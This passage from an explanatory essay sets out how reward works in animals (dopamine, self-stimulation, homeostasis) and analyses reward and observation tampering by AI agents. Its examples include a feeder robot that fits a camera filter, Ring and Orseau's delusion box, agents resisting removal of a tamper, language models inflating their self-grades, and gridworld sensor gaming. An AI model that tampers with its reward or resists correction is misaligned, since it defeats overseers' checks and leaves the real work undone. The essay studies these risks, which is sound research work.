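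In the model that Starkweather and Uchida favour, an animal needs a predictive model to infer its state, but it still learns the state's value from the rewards it receives there. A thirsty mouse would value a large-reward block highly because such blocks have brought 10 µL of water. The dopamine response also depended on the water itself. On the first trial of each block, before the mouse could tell what kind of block it was in, the response rose with the amount it drank. On the second trial the amount was the same, but the prediction subtracted from it had changed.

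## What counts as reward for an animal

In the equation δ = r + γV(b′) − V(b), the two predictions depend on beliefs, but the reward r does not. The belief-state experiments tested the predictions. When Babayan and colleagues compared models of their block task, every model used the same simplified error, δ = r − V, with r set by the amount of sweet water delivered on that trial. The models differed only in whether V depended on the odour or on the mouse's belief about the block. Since r did not depend on beliefs in any of the models, the comparison could not have shown that it does.

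The recordings do contain some evidence on this, though. Suppose the mice were rewarded for being in a large-reward block, so that r was their belief in "large" instead of the amount they drank. A first drink of 2 or 4 µL would leave that belief near zero, and 6 or 8 µL would bring it close to one. Unless the mice had a very poor sense of volume, their first-trial responses should have jumped in the middle of the range. Instead, the responses rose steadily with volume, and a straight line fitted them best. On the second trial, a drink of the same size would only confirm what the mouse already believed, so the prediction error would be close to zero for all six sizes. Babayan and colleagues found that second-trial responses rose and fell across the sizes, which makes more sense if the reward depends on the amount drunk and only the prediction depends on the block.

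But the thirsty mice were drinking 10% sucrose in water, which tastes sweet, supplies calories and relieves thirst. Babayan and colleagues measured the response during the first second after delivery, long before the water could have reached the blood, so the response almost certainly came from sensations in the mouth. Those sensations may be rewarding in themselves, or they may only predict a later benefit. The equation adds r and γV(b′), so a recording of δ cannot distinguish a rewarding taste from one that predicts a later reward. To distinguish them, experimenters have to separate effects that a normal drink produces together.

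### Reward from an electrode

The most drastic way to do this is to leave out the drink. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) reported that rats would work to have their own brains stimulated. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, the discovery began when Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot in an open field where it had been stimulated.

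*Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes the experiments that followed. Pressing a pedal delivered a current for at most half a second, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more. When the pedal did nothing, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and at most five times an hour after that. With a rewarding electrode, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and as many as 7,000 times at the best sites. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats also crossed an electrified grid to reach the pedal, enduring more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure to eat.

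Olds used a maze with the pedal at the far end to test whether the current simply made a rat repeat its last movement. The rats' first run of each day, before any stimulation that day, took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. They had learned where the stimulation was and ran to it without needing a fresh dose first.

Olds argued that these results counted against the leading theory of the time, which held that reward is only the reduction of a bodily need, because the electrode supplied neither food nor water. But at some sites, hunger or hormone levels still affected how much a rat worked for the current. At one, with a weak current, a rat pressed about three times as often when hungry as when full. At another, a castrated rat stopped working for even the strongest current as its testosterone fell, and started again after an injection. Olds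 concluded that the current was firing cells that normally respond to food or sex. At such sites, the electrode seems to insert a signal partway along a pathway that hunger or hormones still regulate.

It is less clear whether the electrode supplies r or δ. If each press delivers a reward of 1, the predicted value of pressing climbs towards 1 and levels off as the error shrinks to zero. If the current instead forces an error of +1 whatever the rat predicted, the predicted value rises by the same amount with every press, without limit. A rat would press persistently in either case, so its rate of pressing reveals little about which is happening. The pressing does show that something can train an animal's behaviour without improving its condition. However, an experimenter implanted this shortcut, and the rats found it by stepping on a pedal rather than devising it themselves.

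Reports from people suggest that such stimulation need not feel good. The best-known case is a patient of the psychiatrist Robert Heath, labelled B-19, who stimulated himself about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when it ended, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. Heath wrote that the electrode gave the patient feelings of pleasure, but Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, found no quotation in Heath's account in which the patient himself called it pleasant. The stimulation made him want sex and more stimulation, but it did not substitute for sex. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* likewise describes two patients who stimulated themselves at high rates for reasons other than pleasure, and Portenoy (1986), in *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation*, reports a woman who became addicted to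 stimulating her thalamus through an electrode.

Berridge and Kringelbach also discuss people who received electrodes in the nucleus accumbens for depression. These patients usually could not tell whether the current was on. When researchers switched it on for one man, he remarked that he had never visited Cologne Cathedral, and he went the next day. Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that most such electrodes increase "wanting", the pull that a goal exerts, rather than "liking", the pleasure of having it. This complicates using self-stimulation as evidence about r, because a current that briefly strengthens wanting could produce rapid pressing without teaching the animal anything. The maze times are better evidence than the pressing rates because the rats ran faster each day before the current came on.

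### Drugs and sweeteners

Drugs can act on the same brain systems. According to *Heroin and its metabolites*, heroin makes stimulation of the hypothalamus more effective in rats, at doses they will work to give themselves. Morphine does the same, and its effect did not fade over several weeks of increasing doses. Drugs that raise dopamine also seem to affect wanting more than liking. Berridge and Kringelbach report that the size of the dopamine surge after amphetamine matches people's ratings of wanting the drug more closely than their ratings of liking it. Some people with Parkinson's disease who take high doses of drugs that mimic dopamine begin to gamble or shop compulsively, usually without describing intense pleasure.

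An artificial sweetener acts at an earlier stage than an electrode. It activates the same receptors on the tongue as sugar but supplies no useful energy. Using a sweetener is like painting the feeder's lamp green, while using an electrode is more like overwriting the robot's score. The comparison is loose, since an animal has no designer whose intentions could define tampering. Animals are attracted to sweeteners from the start, which suggests that sweetness itself is rewarding, or at least that animals are born treating it as a sign that reward will follow.

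However, sweetness does not account for all of sugar's appeal. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* notes that mice without working sweet receptors can still develop a strong preference for sugar. *Learning of food preferences* describes a 48-hour test in which normal mice at first drank similar amounts of a glucose solution and an artificially sweetened one, but strongly preferred the glucose by the end. Some of this appeal seems to come from the gut. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* describes experiments that silenced nerve cells carrying signals from the gut to the brain. The mice no longer developed a preference for sugar, but were still attracted to sweetness.

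Mice can also come to prefer a sugar that their bodies cannot burn. Researchers gave them a modified glucose that binds to the intestine's glucose transporter, and in the same kind of 48-hour test the mice came to prefer it to an artificial sweetener, much as they did real glucose. But *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* reports that mice greatly preferred flavours paired with infusions of real glucose into the stomach to flavours paired with infusions of the modified kind. When the experimenters infused the two sugars into the portal vein, which carries blood from the gut to the liver, only real glucose raised dopamine. So the modified glucose activated a sensor in the gut wall but did not trigger a later response that depends on metabolism.

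Researchers still disagree about the route, though the obvious candidate is the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem. In *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication*, Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues (2025) traced a response from the glucose transporter through the vagus to the frontal cortex, by way of dopamine. But several older studies covered in *Learning of food preferences* found that animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after the nerve's branches below the diaphragm were cut. Recordings in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell* show that the vagus also responds to artificial sweeteners in the intestine, so overall activity in the nerve cannot distinguish sugar from sweeteners. The mouse experiments also don't establish how people choose food. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners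 Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* accepts that sweetness and calories reinforce behaviour separately in animals, but finds it unproven that the same mechanisms govern children's choices.

### Water that arrives ten minutes later

The clearest evidence that dopamine neurons respond to bodily state comes from experiments on thirst. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) let thirsty mice drink for five minutes while recording from individual dopamine neurons. About 22% of the neurons responded during licking, and 39% became active roughly ten minutes after drinking began, when the bottle was already gone. When the mice drank salty water, which dehydrates them, the neurons responded to the drinking but the later response didn't occur. Pumping plain water straight into the stomach was enough to produce the later response, which followed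 the concentration of dissolved substances in the blood. That concentration falls as the body takes up water.

To test whether mice learn from this late signal, Grove and colleagues paired one flavour with an infusion of water into the stomach and another with salt solution. Each lick triggered the infusion, so the mice could not at first tell from the taste how each drink would affect their bodies. After a few sessions, they strongly preferred the flavour paired with water. In a second version, the mice had only ten minutes to drink, and the experimenters silenced the dopamine neurons after removing the bottle. These mice formed no preference. Their dopamine neurons had behaved normally during drinking, so the mice must have needed the later activity to learn.

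This looks like a reward that arrives ten minutes after the drink, but it doesn't fully fit the prediction-error equation. A mouse that has drunk water all its life should expect to be rehydrated afterwards, so there should be no prediction error. The expectation may be too vague to cancel a change that unfolds over tens of minutes, or these neurons may be tracking hydration itself. The location of the signal is also unusual, because the prolonged dopamine release after absorption was in the midbrain and the dorsal striatum, whereas drinking released dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, which features in many prediction-error studies. The learning experiment shows that the late activity matters for learning, but doesn't show that it is a prediction error.

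An animal's bodily state also changes how much the same food is worth to it. Rats work harder for food when they are hungrier, and animals' expressions in response to a sweet taste change as they become full. Therefore r cannot be a fixed number for each mouthful. Berridge and Kringelbach point out that many experiments hide this by keeping the animals in one state throughout, such as mildly thirsty. Babayan and colleagues restricted their mice's water for the whole experiment, so it is reasonable to treat 10 µL as worth the same on every trial, but the experiment cannot show how thirst affects r.

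Brains do not have direct access to thirst or hunger either. Dehydration activates cells in a small brain region, the subfornical organ, and these cells make an animal drink. When Grove and colleagues artificially activated them in mice that needed no water, the mice drank voraciously. As the water entered their stomachs, their dopamine neurons responded as strongly as if the mice had been dehydrated. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) induced hunger in a similar way in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*. When they stimulated cells that promote hunger, dopamine neurons responded more to cues for food, but not to cues for water. The responses to food cues were even larger than in natural hunger.

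The gut and blood experiments therefore place the relevant signal in the intestine, the bloodstream and the hypothalamus rather than on the tongue, but it is still a signal. Signals from deeper in the body are harder to fake. A sweetener produces a false signal at the tongue, and the modified glucose produces one at the gut wall, but without an experimenter's help a mouse has few ways to change the concentration of its blood other than drinking.

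### Reward as movement towards a set point

If the same mouthful is worth more to a hungry animal, a theory of reward needs to include the animal's internal state. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, define reward as movement towards a bodily set point. They list the quantities that the body regulates, such as glucose and temperature, as H = (h₁, h₂, …), with ideal values h₁*, h₂* and so on. An animal's drive is its overall distance from those values:

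D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

If something the animal consumes changes its state by K, the reward is the resulting drop in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

The numbers n and m control how fast drive grows with distance. Keramati and Gutkin show that choosing n > m > 1 reproduces several known facts about motivation. With n = 4 and m = 2 and only one quantity out of balance, drive is the square of the deficit. Suppose an animal lacks 6 units of energy and each sip of a sugary drink supplies 2. The first sip cuts the deficit from 6 to 4, for a reward of 36 − 16 = 20. The second and third sips give rewards of 12 and 4. A fourth would take the animal 2 units past its set point, for a reward of −4. The drink becomes less rewarding as the animal fills up, even though the animal has learned nothing new about it.

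The value of a sip also depends on the animal's other needs. A sip that reduces an energy deficit from 3 to 1 is worth 9 − 1 = 8. If the animal also lacks 6 units of water, which the sip does not supply, the drive falls only from √(3⁴ + 6⁴) ≈ 37.1 to √(1⁴ + 6⁴) ≈ 36.0, so the same energy is worth about 1.1. This fits evidence that one strong need suppresses interest in satisfying another.

Since reward is a difference between two drives, one might expect an animal to profit by starving itself and then eating. Discounting rules this out. Writing Dₜ for the drive at step t, the total discounted reward is

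Σₜ γᵗ(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁) = D₀ − (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗDₜ₊₁.

The animal cannot change its starting drive D₀, so with γ below 1 it collects the most reward by lowering its drive as far and as early as possible and keeping it low. The behaviour that earns the most reward then also keeps the animal healthy. If γ were exactly 1, total reward would depend only on the starting and final drives, and a dangerous rise in drive between them would not reduce it.

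The timing of dopamine responses poses a difficulty. A drink changes the body's state only after minutes, but dopamine neurons respond to it almost immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suggest that the brain estimates the change from taste and smell. The reward is then D(H) − D(H + K̂), where K̂ is the estimated effect, while the body itself changes by the true effect K. The proof that reward and health agree holds only if the estimate is unbiased. A sweetener shows what can go wrong:

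| Sip | Reward from a sugary drink | Reward from a sweetener that tastes the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 |
| 4 | −4 | 20 |

Each sip of the sweetener is as rewarding as the first, because the animal's deficit stays at 6. An animal that never corrected its estimate could keep getting reward while it starved.

Keramati and Gutkin find support for separating K̂ from K in an older experiment. Thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected it, and a yellow key began to deliver water, by mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. Only the first group learned to peck the yellow key, so it was tasting the water that made animals repeat the action. In a related experiment, animals received different proportions of their water by the two routes and stopped once they had taken in a certain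 total, so the water itself made them stop, whichever route it took.

The mice in Grove and colleagues' experiment, however, did learn from water in the stomach, as long as it came with a flavour. This is compatible with homeostatic theory, since Keramati and Gutkin allow that animals may learn what a taste will do for the body. But if they do, K̂ is itself a learned forecast and needs a training signal, which the late dopamine response might provide. The reward at the mouth would then behave much like a value function, and a reward based on the later change in the body would correct it.

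This mechanism is closer to a belief-based reward than any other proposed for animals. The brain cannot observe what a mouthful will do for the body, so it estimates the effect and computes reward from the estimate. The resemblance is limited because K̂ is a single estimate, not a set of probabilities, and it concerns the animal's own body. The theory does not make a mouse's belief that it is in a large-reward block, or at the correct port, rewarding in itself. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* later used the theory to explain why the dopamine response to salt depends on the need for sodium, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* used it to simulate feeding over long periods.

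### Preferences in active inference

Active inference, a theory developed largely by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, has no separate reward term. An agent's predictive model includes expectations about what it will experience, and the agent acts to make them come true. In this theory, preferring water means expecting to find it. Keramati and Gutkin note that their drive can be interpreted similarly, as how improbable it is to find a living animal in a given bodily state.

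The usual version of active inference attaches preferences to observations. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library in which a component called C assigns a probability to each possible observation, with higher probabilities for preferred observations. If C gives 0.9 to a bodily sensor reading "hydrated" and 0.1 to "dehydrated", the first is better by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1, or about 2.2. The agent also favours actions that reduce its uncertainty about hidden states, especially when its preferences are weak. It uses its beliefs to predict which observations an action will bring, but C ranks the observations themselves.

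Some versions attach preferences to states instead. In *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*, FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2015) give the agent a preferred probability for each hidden state at the end of a task. The agent rates a plan by how closely the probabilities of the final states it expects match the preferred ones. This differs slightly from maximising reward. If the agent's preferred probabilities are 0.8 for "hydrated" and 0.2 for "dehydrated", a plan that leads to hydration 80% of the time matches perfectly and scores better than one that always leads to hydration. The difference from reward maximisation shrinks as the preferences become more extreme.

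A newer variant falls between the two. In *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles*, Poschl (2026) gives an agent several sets of preferences over outcomes and weights each set according to the agent's belief about the hidden context. An agent that is 70% sure it is in one context relies mainly on that context's preferences. The agent still prefers outcomes, but which outcomes it prefers depends on its beliefs. Poschl tested the idea on simulated choices, so we don't yet know whether animals work this way.

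Preferences over observations and preferences over states can lead to different choices when a sensor misleads. The immediate appeal of sweeteners fits a preference for an observation. The later shift to real sugar could equally reflect a preference for being nourished or a preference for signals from the gut and liver. To distinguish the two, an experiment would have to hold all those signals fixed while changing how nourished the animal was. The animal's senses could not detect that change, so it could respond only to what it had inferred from earlier events. None of the feeding and drinking experiments tested for that.

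FitzGerald and colleagues also offer a different explanation of why stimulating dopamine neurons can train an animal. They propose that stimulation produces a false belief about the outcome. In their model, dopamine represents the agent's confidence in its plans, and high confidence biases the agent towards believing that those plans have succeeded. When they held the simulated dopamine signal high at the end of a trial, the agent inferred that it had won when it had not, and learned that the preceding cue led to winning. The evidence so far is a simulation. Patients who cannot tell whether their electrode is on provide little obvious support for the explanation, though the belief in the model need not be conscious.

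## Why an agent rewarded for observations may alter them

A mouse can hardly change the concentration of its blood except by drinking, but a robot may be able to reach its own sensors. Suppose a robot looks after an empty feeder, and a program gives it a reward of 1 for every camera reading that shows green. Filling the feeder subtracts 0.3 from the robot's reward, and the lamp then shows green 90% of the time. Putting a green filter over the camera subtracts only 0.05 and makes every reading green. If only one reading counts, the expected net reward is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 for filling the feeder and 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for using the filter, so a robot that maximises its reward will choose the filter.

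| What the robot does | Net reward, one reading | Net reward, ten readings | Food in the feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.20 | 2.00 | no |
| fills the feeder | 0.60 | 8.70 | yes |
| fits the filter | 0.95 | 9.95 | no |
| does both | 0.65 | 9.65 | yes |

A designer could make the filter harder to fit, but the effort penalty needed to deter the robot grows with the number of readings. For a single reading, the robot prefers filling the feeder once the penalty for fitting the filter exceeds 0.4, but for ten readings the penalty must exceed 1.3. The threshold rises because a full feeder's lamp still shows red a tenth of the time, so the filter gains the robot another 0.1 on average with every reading. If the lamp never made that mistake, any penalty above 0.3 would deter the robot, however many readings it took.

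Once the filter is on, the robot sees green whether the feeder is full or empty, so Bayes' rule leaves its belief unchanged. The robot still knows that the feeder is empty, but the program rewards it anyway. (A program that based the reward on the robot's belief would give none here, which is the idea behind belief-based reward.) *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a similar result for agents that plan with exact beliefs about hidden states. If an action that rewires the reward yields more than any genuine reward, it is the best action whatever the agent believes, so an agent can infer the state of the world perfectly and still tamper with its reward.

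### Scoring the whole history

The program that gives reward for green uses only the current image. A designer could instead base the reward on everything the agent has seen and done, including fitting the filter.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected that reinforcement learning in the real world can only produce agents that aim to maximise expected reward, which is not what people want from them. Dewey's alternative builds on what he called an observation-utility maximiser. This agent receives no reward signal. It has a utility function U that gives a number to each complete history of observations and actions, and it chooses the action a for which the expected utility is highest:

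Σₕ P(h | past, a) · U(h).

Here h runs over the possible histories, and P is the agent's estimate of how likely each one is, given what has happened so far and the action it is considering. The agent receives no reward, so it has no reward signal to inflate. Whether it installs the filter still depends on what U counts. Installing it is the best choice if U counts all green readings, but has a drawback and no benefit if U counts only those in histories where the robot left the camera alone.

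Everitt and colleagues show that a suitable history-based reward exists whenever some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably completes the task. The designer can reward the agent for as long as it follows that rule and stop once it deviates. They acknowledge that this is of little practical use, because a designer who knew the rule could program it directly. A designer who did not know it would have to exclude paint and photographs as well as filters, and the robot could exploit any method the designer missed.

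Dewey then proposed agents that start out unsure of their utility function and learn it from evidence. The designers have to specify what counts as evidence, and a mistake there could reintroduce the problem.

### The delusion box

Reinforcement learning theory usually assumes that an agent cannot affect the mechanism that issues its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that, for a general-purpose AI agent, the computer that stores the reward is part of the world the agent can affect.

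In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) represent observation tampering with a delusion box, which sits between the agent and the rest of the world and can alter each observation before the agent receives it. At every step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. At first the box passes observations on unchanged. But a reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

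The agent does not know in advance that there is a box. Let P(DB) be the probability it gives to there being one, and r̄ the average reward per step that it expects to earn without using it. If the agent uses the box, it earns 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not, so the value of using it is at least P(DB). If the agent does not use the box, it earns r̄ in a world that has one and at most 1 in a world that does not. The value of not using it is therefore at most

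P(DB) · r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) · 1 = 1 − P(DB) · (1 − r̄).

Using the box is certainly better once P(DB) exceeds this amount, which rearranges to

P(DB) > 1 / (2 − r̄).

An agent that expects to earn r̄ = 0.6 per step without the box will use the box by the time it is about 71% (1/1.4) sure that the box exists. The threshold approaches 100% as r̄ approaches 1, because an agent already earning nearly the maximum has little to gain.

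The agent might well start trying to use the box earlier. The derivation assumes that honest work earns the full 1 if there is no box and that trying to use a missing box earns nothing. If honest work earned 0.6 in either case, 60% confidence that the box exists would be enough. The agent may give up even less than that by trying, because it sends its program to the box alongside an ordinary action and can keep working.

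An agent without a reward signal may still alter its observations. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations satisfy its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose the box could produce the right observations in three steps, while honest work would take eight. The expected utility of using the box is then at least P(DB) · 2⁻³, and that of honest work is at most 2⁻⁸, so the agent uses the box once P(DB) exceeds 2⁻⁵, or about 3%. This agent is an observation-utility maximiser whose utility function ignores its actions, so it values false observations of success as much as real success.

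Their prediction-seeking agent gets utility for correctly predicting its next observation. The world is complicated and will sometimes surprise it, so it programs the box to show something simple, such as the same image forever. Both of these agents must replace their observations to use the box, so they can no longer see the world. The reinforcement learning agent can replace just the reward and still see everything else.

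The knowledge-seeking agent gets utility from ruling out possible worlds. The box shows it only observations it has chosen itself, which reveal nothing about the world. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that the best version of this agent will not consistently use the box, and they suggest that such an agent may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence. But it avoids the box only because it has no task that a false observation could appear to complete. A knowledge-seeking robot would have no reason to keep the feeder full, and might empty it to learn what happens.

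An agent that has set its reward to the maximum can still lose that reward. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a program that makes the box output zero. The optimal reinforcement learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. Similarly, anyone who came to remove the feeder robot's filter would threaten its future reward, so the robot might resist them as well as neglect its work.

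An agent may not learn from experience that its reward was supposed to stand for something else. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that has to work out what its rewards are meant to indicate. It may conclude that its designers were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute that. For instance, if the feeder robot tests the filter, the reward arrives without any food. This is evidence against the idea that food earns reward, and it is exactly what the robot would expect if green images earned it.

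### A path through the camera

Everitt and colleagues analyse the problem with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and different symbols mark the agent's decisions and rewards. For the feeder, one path runs from the robot's action to the state of the feeder, then to the camera image, and then to the reward. Filling the feeder works through this path. The other path bypasses the feeder:

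action → observation function → observation → reward.

The observation function maps the facts that matter to what the camera shows. Fitting the filter changes this mapping, so an empty feeder produces the same image as a full one.

A path from the robot's actions through the observation function to its reward makes it possible for tampering to increase the reward, but does not prove that the robot will tamper. Changing the function may have no effect on the reward or may lower it. Everitt and colleagues therefore conclude only that a standard reinforcement learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its inputs. Whether it tampers depends on the sizes of the rewards and costs. If the filter has a cost of 0.5, for example, it is worth 0.5 for a single reading, and the robot fills the feeder instead.

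In one example, an agent moves around a small grid and earns reward for diamonds it sees in a goal area. It can see only four squares at a time. Stepping on a special square adds a fake diamond to its view, like a picture taped to part of the lens, and the picture stays there as the agent moves. The agent earns the most by covering all four squares of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

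However, altering its observations can also reduce an agent's later rewards, because the agent uses what it sees to decide what to do. In the diagram, arrows also run from each observation to the agent's next action and on to later rewards. Suppose the feeder robot needs the same camera to find its charger. If the filter makes it miss the charger half the time, and each miss reduces future reward by 2, the filter's net value is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so the robot is better off filling the feeder.

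This restrains the robot only while it needs the part of the image it would have to fake. It might memorize the way to the charger, or cover just the corner of the lens where the lamp appears. If the scoring program used a separate camera, the robot could cover that one and keep its own view clear. Everitt and colleagues note that this setup strengthens the incentive to tamper. A designer might still choose it to put the scoring camera out of reach, but would then rely entirely on the camera being hard to reach.

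### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) prove that tampering is always the best choice under certain conditions, and then train language models in a setting meant to meet those conditions. In the proof, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on observations. Task actions affect observations only by changing the state of the world, whereas tampering affects them directly. Africa and Ting also assume that the agent can always tamper, that tampering brings an expected reward of 1 in every state, and that no task action brings an expected reward above r_task, which is less than 1.

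An agent that tampers at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). No policy can collect more. An agent that spends one step on the task and then acts as well as possible collects at most r_task + γ/(1 − γ). Subtracting gives

1/(1 − γ) − r_task − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r_task,

which is above zero. The result holds for every discount factor below 1, so even an agent that cared only about its next reward would tamper.

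The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. In the feeder example without costs, r_task is 0.9 and the filter gives at least 0.1 more reward. With a perfect lamp, filling would also bring a reward of 1, and the proof would not apply. The proof also assumes that tampering has no cost and always succeeds.

In the experiment, tampering meant inflating a grade. Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They scored the first two against known answers and the third by word overlap with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

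The experiment had three conditions. In the control condition, the model received the external score as its reward. In the "honest" condition, it also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the self-grading condition, the grade was the reward. The last two conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from whether the grade set the reward, not from the act of grading.

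When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward climbed to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, inflation reached about 0.92 under self-grading and 0.55 when the grade had no effect on reward, so more than half of it appeared without any reward for it. On film reviews, inflation was only about 0.20 under self-grading and close to zero or negative in the honest condition. Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

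The self-grading reward didn't depend on the quality of the answer, so training gave the models no incentive to write better summaries. The experiment shows that training can raise a grade that a model controls, but it doesn't show a model giving up a rewarded task for a trick that earned more reward. Africa and Ting also point out that the models were small and the tampering action very simple. Larger models might resist grade inflation, or might exploit their graders less obviously.

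### Agents that could do the work instead

Some newer experiments let the agent choose between doing its task and hiding the problem from its sensor. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a simulated robot that could vacuum up four patches of dirt and carry them to a bin, or cover them with rugs. A simple sensor counted the squares that did not look dirty. After 500 training episodes, the robot scored 23 out of 24 on the sensor, but it had covered two patches and put nothing in the bin.

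Osei wrote one policy by hand that covered the dirt with rugs and another that cleaned it. Across 20 layouts, covering scored 24.0 on average, barely more than the 23.9 for cleaning. But covering takes a single action, while cleaning takes a long sequence that a robot exploring at random seldom completes. This suggests that a robot can learn a trick because it is easier to discover, even when it brings little extra reward. Osei trained the robot on only one layout, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often.

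A sensor fault can have a similar effect without any special tampering action. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a simulated walking robot whose sensor malfunctions when the robot moves fast and hits the ground hard, adding ten times the contact force to its reward. Excluding this added reward, a robot trained with the fault performed worse than one trained without the fault.

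Language models have also faced a version of this choice. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested several on a text version of a tomato-watering game in which a bucket can make all the tomatoes look watered. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had a visible score of 13.26 and a true score of 3.41, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, scored 5.01 on both. The gap is consistent with GPT-5-mini having used the bucket. But it is weak evidence that the model was trying to raise its score, because Çağatan and Zhao did not train the models on this game and the prompt explained neither the goal nor how the scoring worked.

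### What the proofs assume

Ring and Orseau's threshold and Africa and Ting's proof both concern which choices bring an agent the most reward. They apply to an agent that plans to maximise its reward signal and can easily change that signal. A real agent may differ from this description in several ways.

An agent can filter its observations for an immediate reward, but other kinds of tampering need preparation, and it may not plan far enough ahead for those. *MONA* (2025) includes a game called Camera Dropbox, in which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with another box can score more than once. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original data that an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ended up exploiting the camera 91.5% of the time. *MONA*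 proposes training the agent to optimise over only a short horizon, with rewards from an overseer that judges the longer-term consequences. The exploitation rate for an agent trained this way was zero, though blocking the camera was no harder.

An agent may also never discover that it can tamper. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* describes a simulated robot arm whose random movements were very unlikely to result in tampering. The arm usually discovered tampering only when its target happened to lie inside the region where tampering was possible.

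Finally, an agent that tampers may do badly even when judged by its own reward. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents were rewarded for reaching the goal and also received a homeostatic reward, of the kind Keramati and Gutkin proposed, for satisfying three artificial needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Some agents also had a button that reset all three needs to zero, which is like ending hunger without eating. Pressing it is reward-input tampering, because it changes the needs from which the reward is calculated.

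Each need starts at 0.5, so the drive, which is the sum of their squares, starts at 0.75. The homeostatic reward is the drop in drive, so an agent can collect at most 0.75 from it in total, however often it presses the button. Reaching the goal brings further reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the door game, and every one had a route to the goal worth at least 1.46 in total. On the best of the routes he compared, the agent pressed the button once or twice and still reached the goal.

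The trained agents did not learn to do this. They learned to solve the game in 2 of 80 training runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Agents with the button earned about 0.7 per game, less than half of what was available. Their behaviour remained close to random, although their needs stayed low. Pressing the button satisfies the needs that would otherwise have made it rewarding to pick up the key and open the door, so the agents may have lost useful hints. This cannot be the full explanation, because in one setting agents with no homeostatic reward solved the game in 11 of 20 runs, while those with both the reward and the button solved it in 1 of 20.

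*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse with an additional reward designed by an automated search. A free reset button cut successful runs from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. An easy way to tamper can therefore ruin learning even when the best policy would still do the task, a case the proofs do not cover.

Raising the penalty for each press of Metoyer's button from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the number of successful runs from 3 of 20 to all 20. In seven of the runs with the higher penalty, the agent still pressed the button at least once per game on average. Penalizing every press avoids the problem with the feeder's filter, where the agent is penalized once and can then get any number of false readings. But a designer can only penalize tampering that the system detects, and Metoyer knew exactly which action to penalize.

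The proofs also assume that the agent tries to maximise the signal, which training it with a reward does not guarantee.

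## Rewarding the agent's beliefs about the world

The filter increases the feeder robot's total reward because the program rewards green images. Suppose the designer rewrites the program so that, after three lamp readings, it gives the robot a single reward equal to the robot's belief that the feeder is full. This time the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that there is food inside. Filling the feeder still subtracts 0.3 from the robot's total reward, and fitting the filter still subtracts 0.05.

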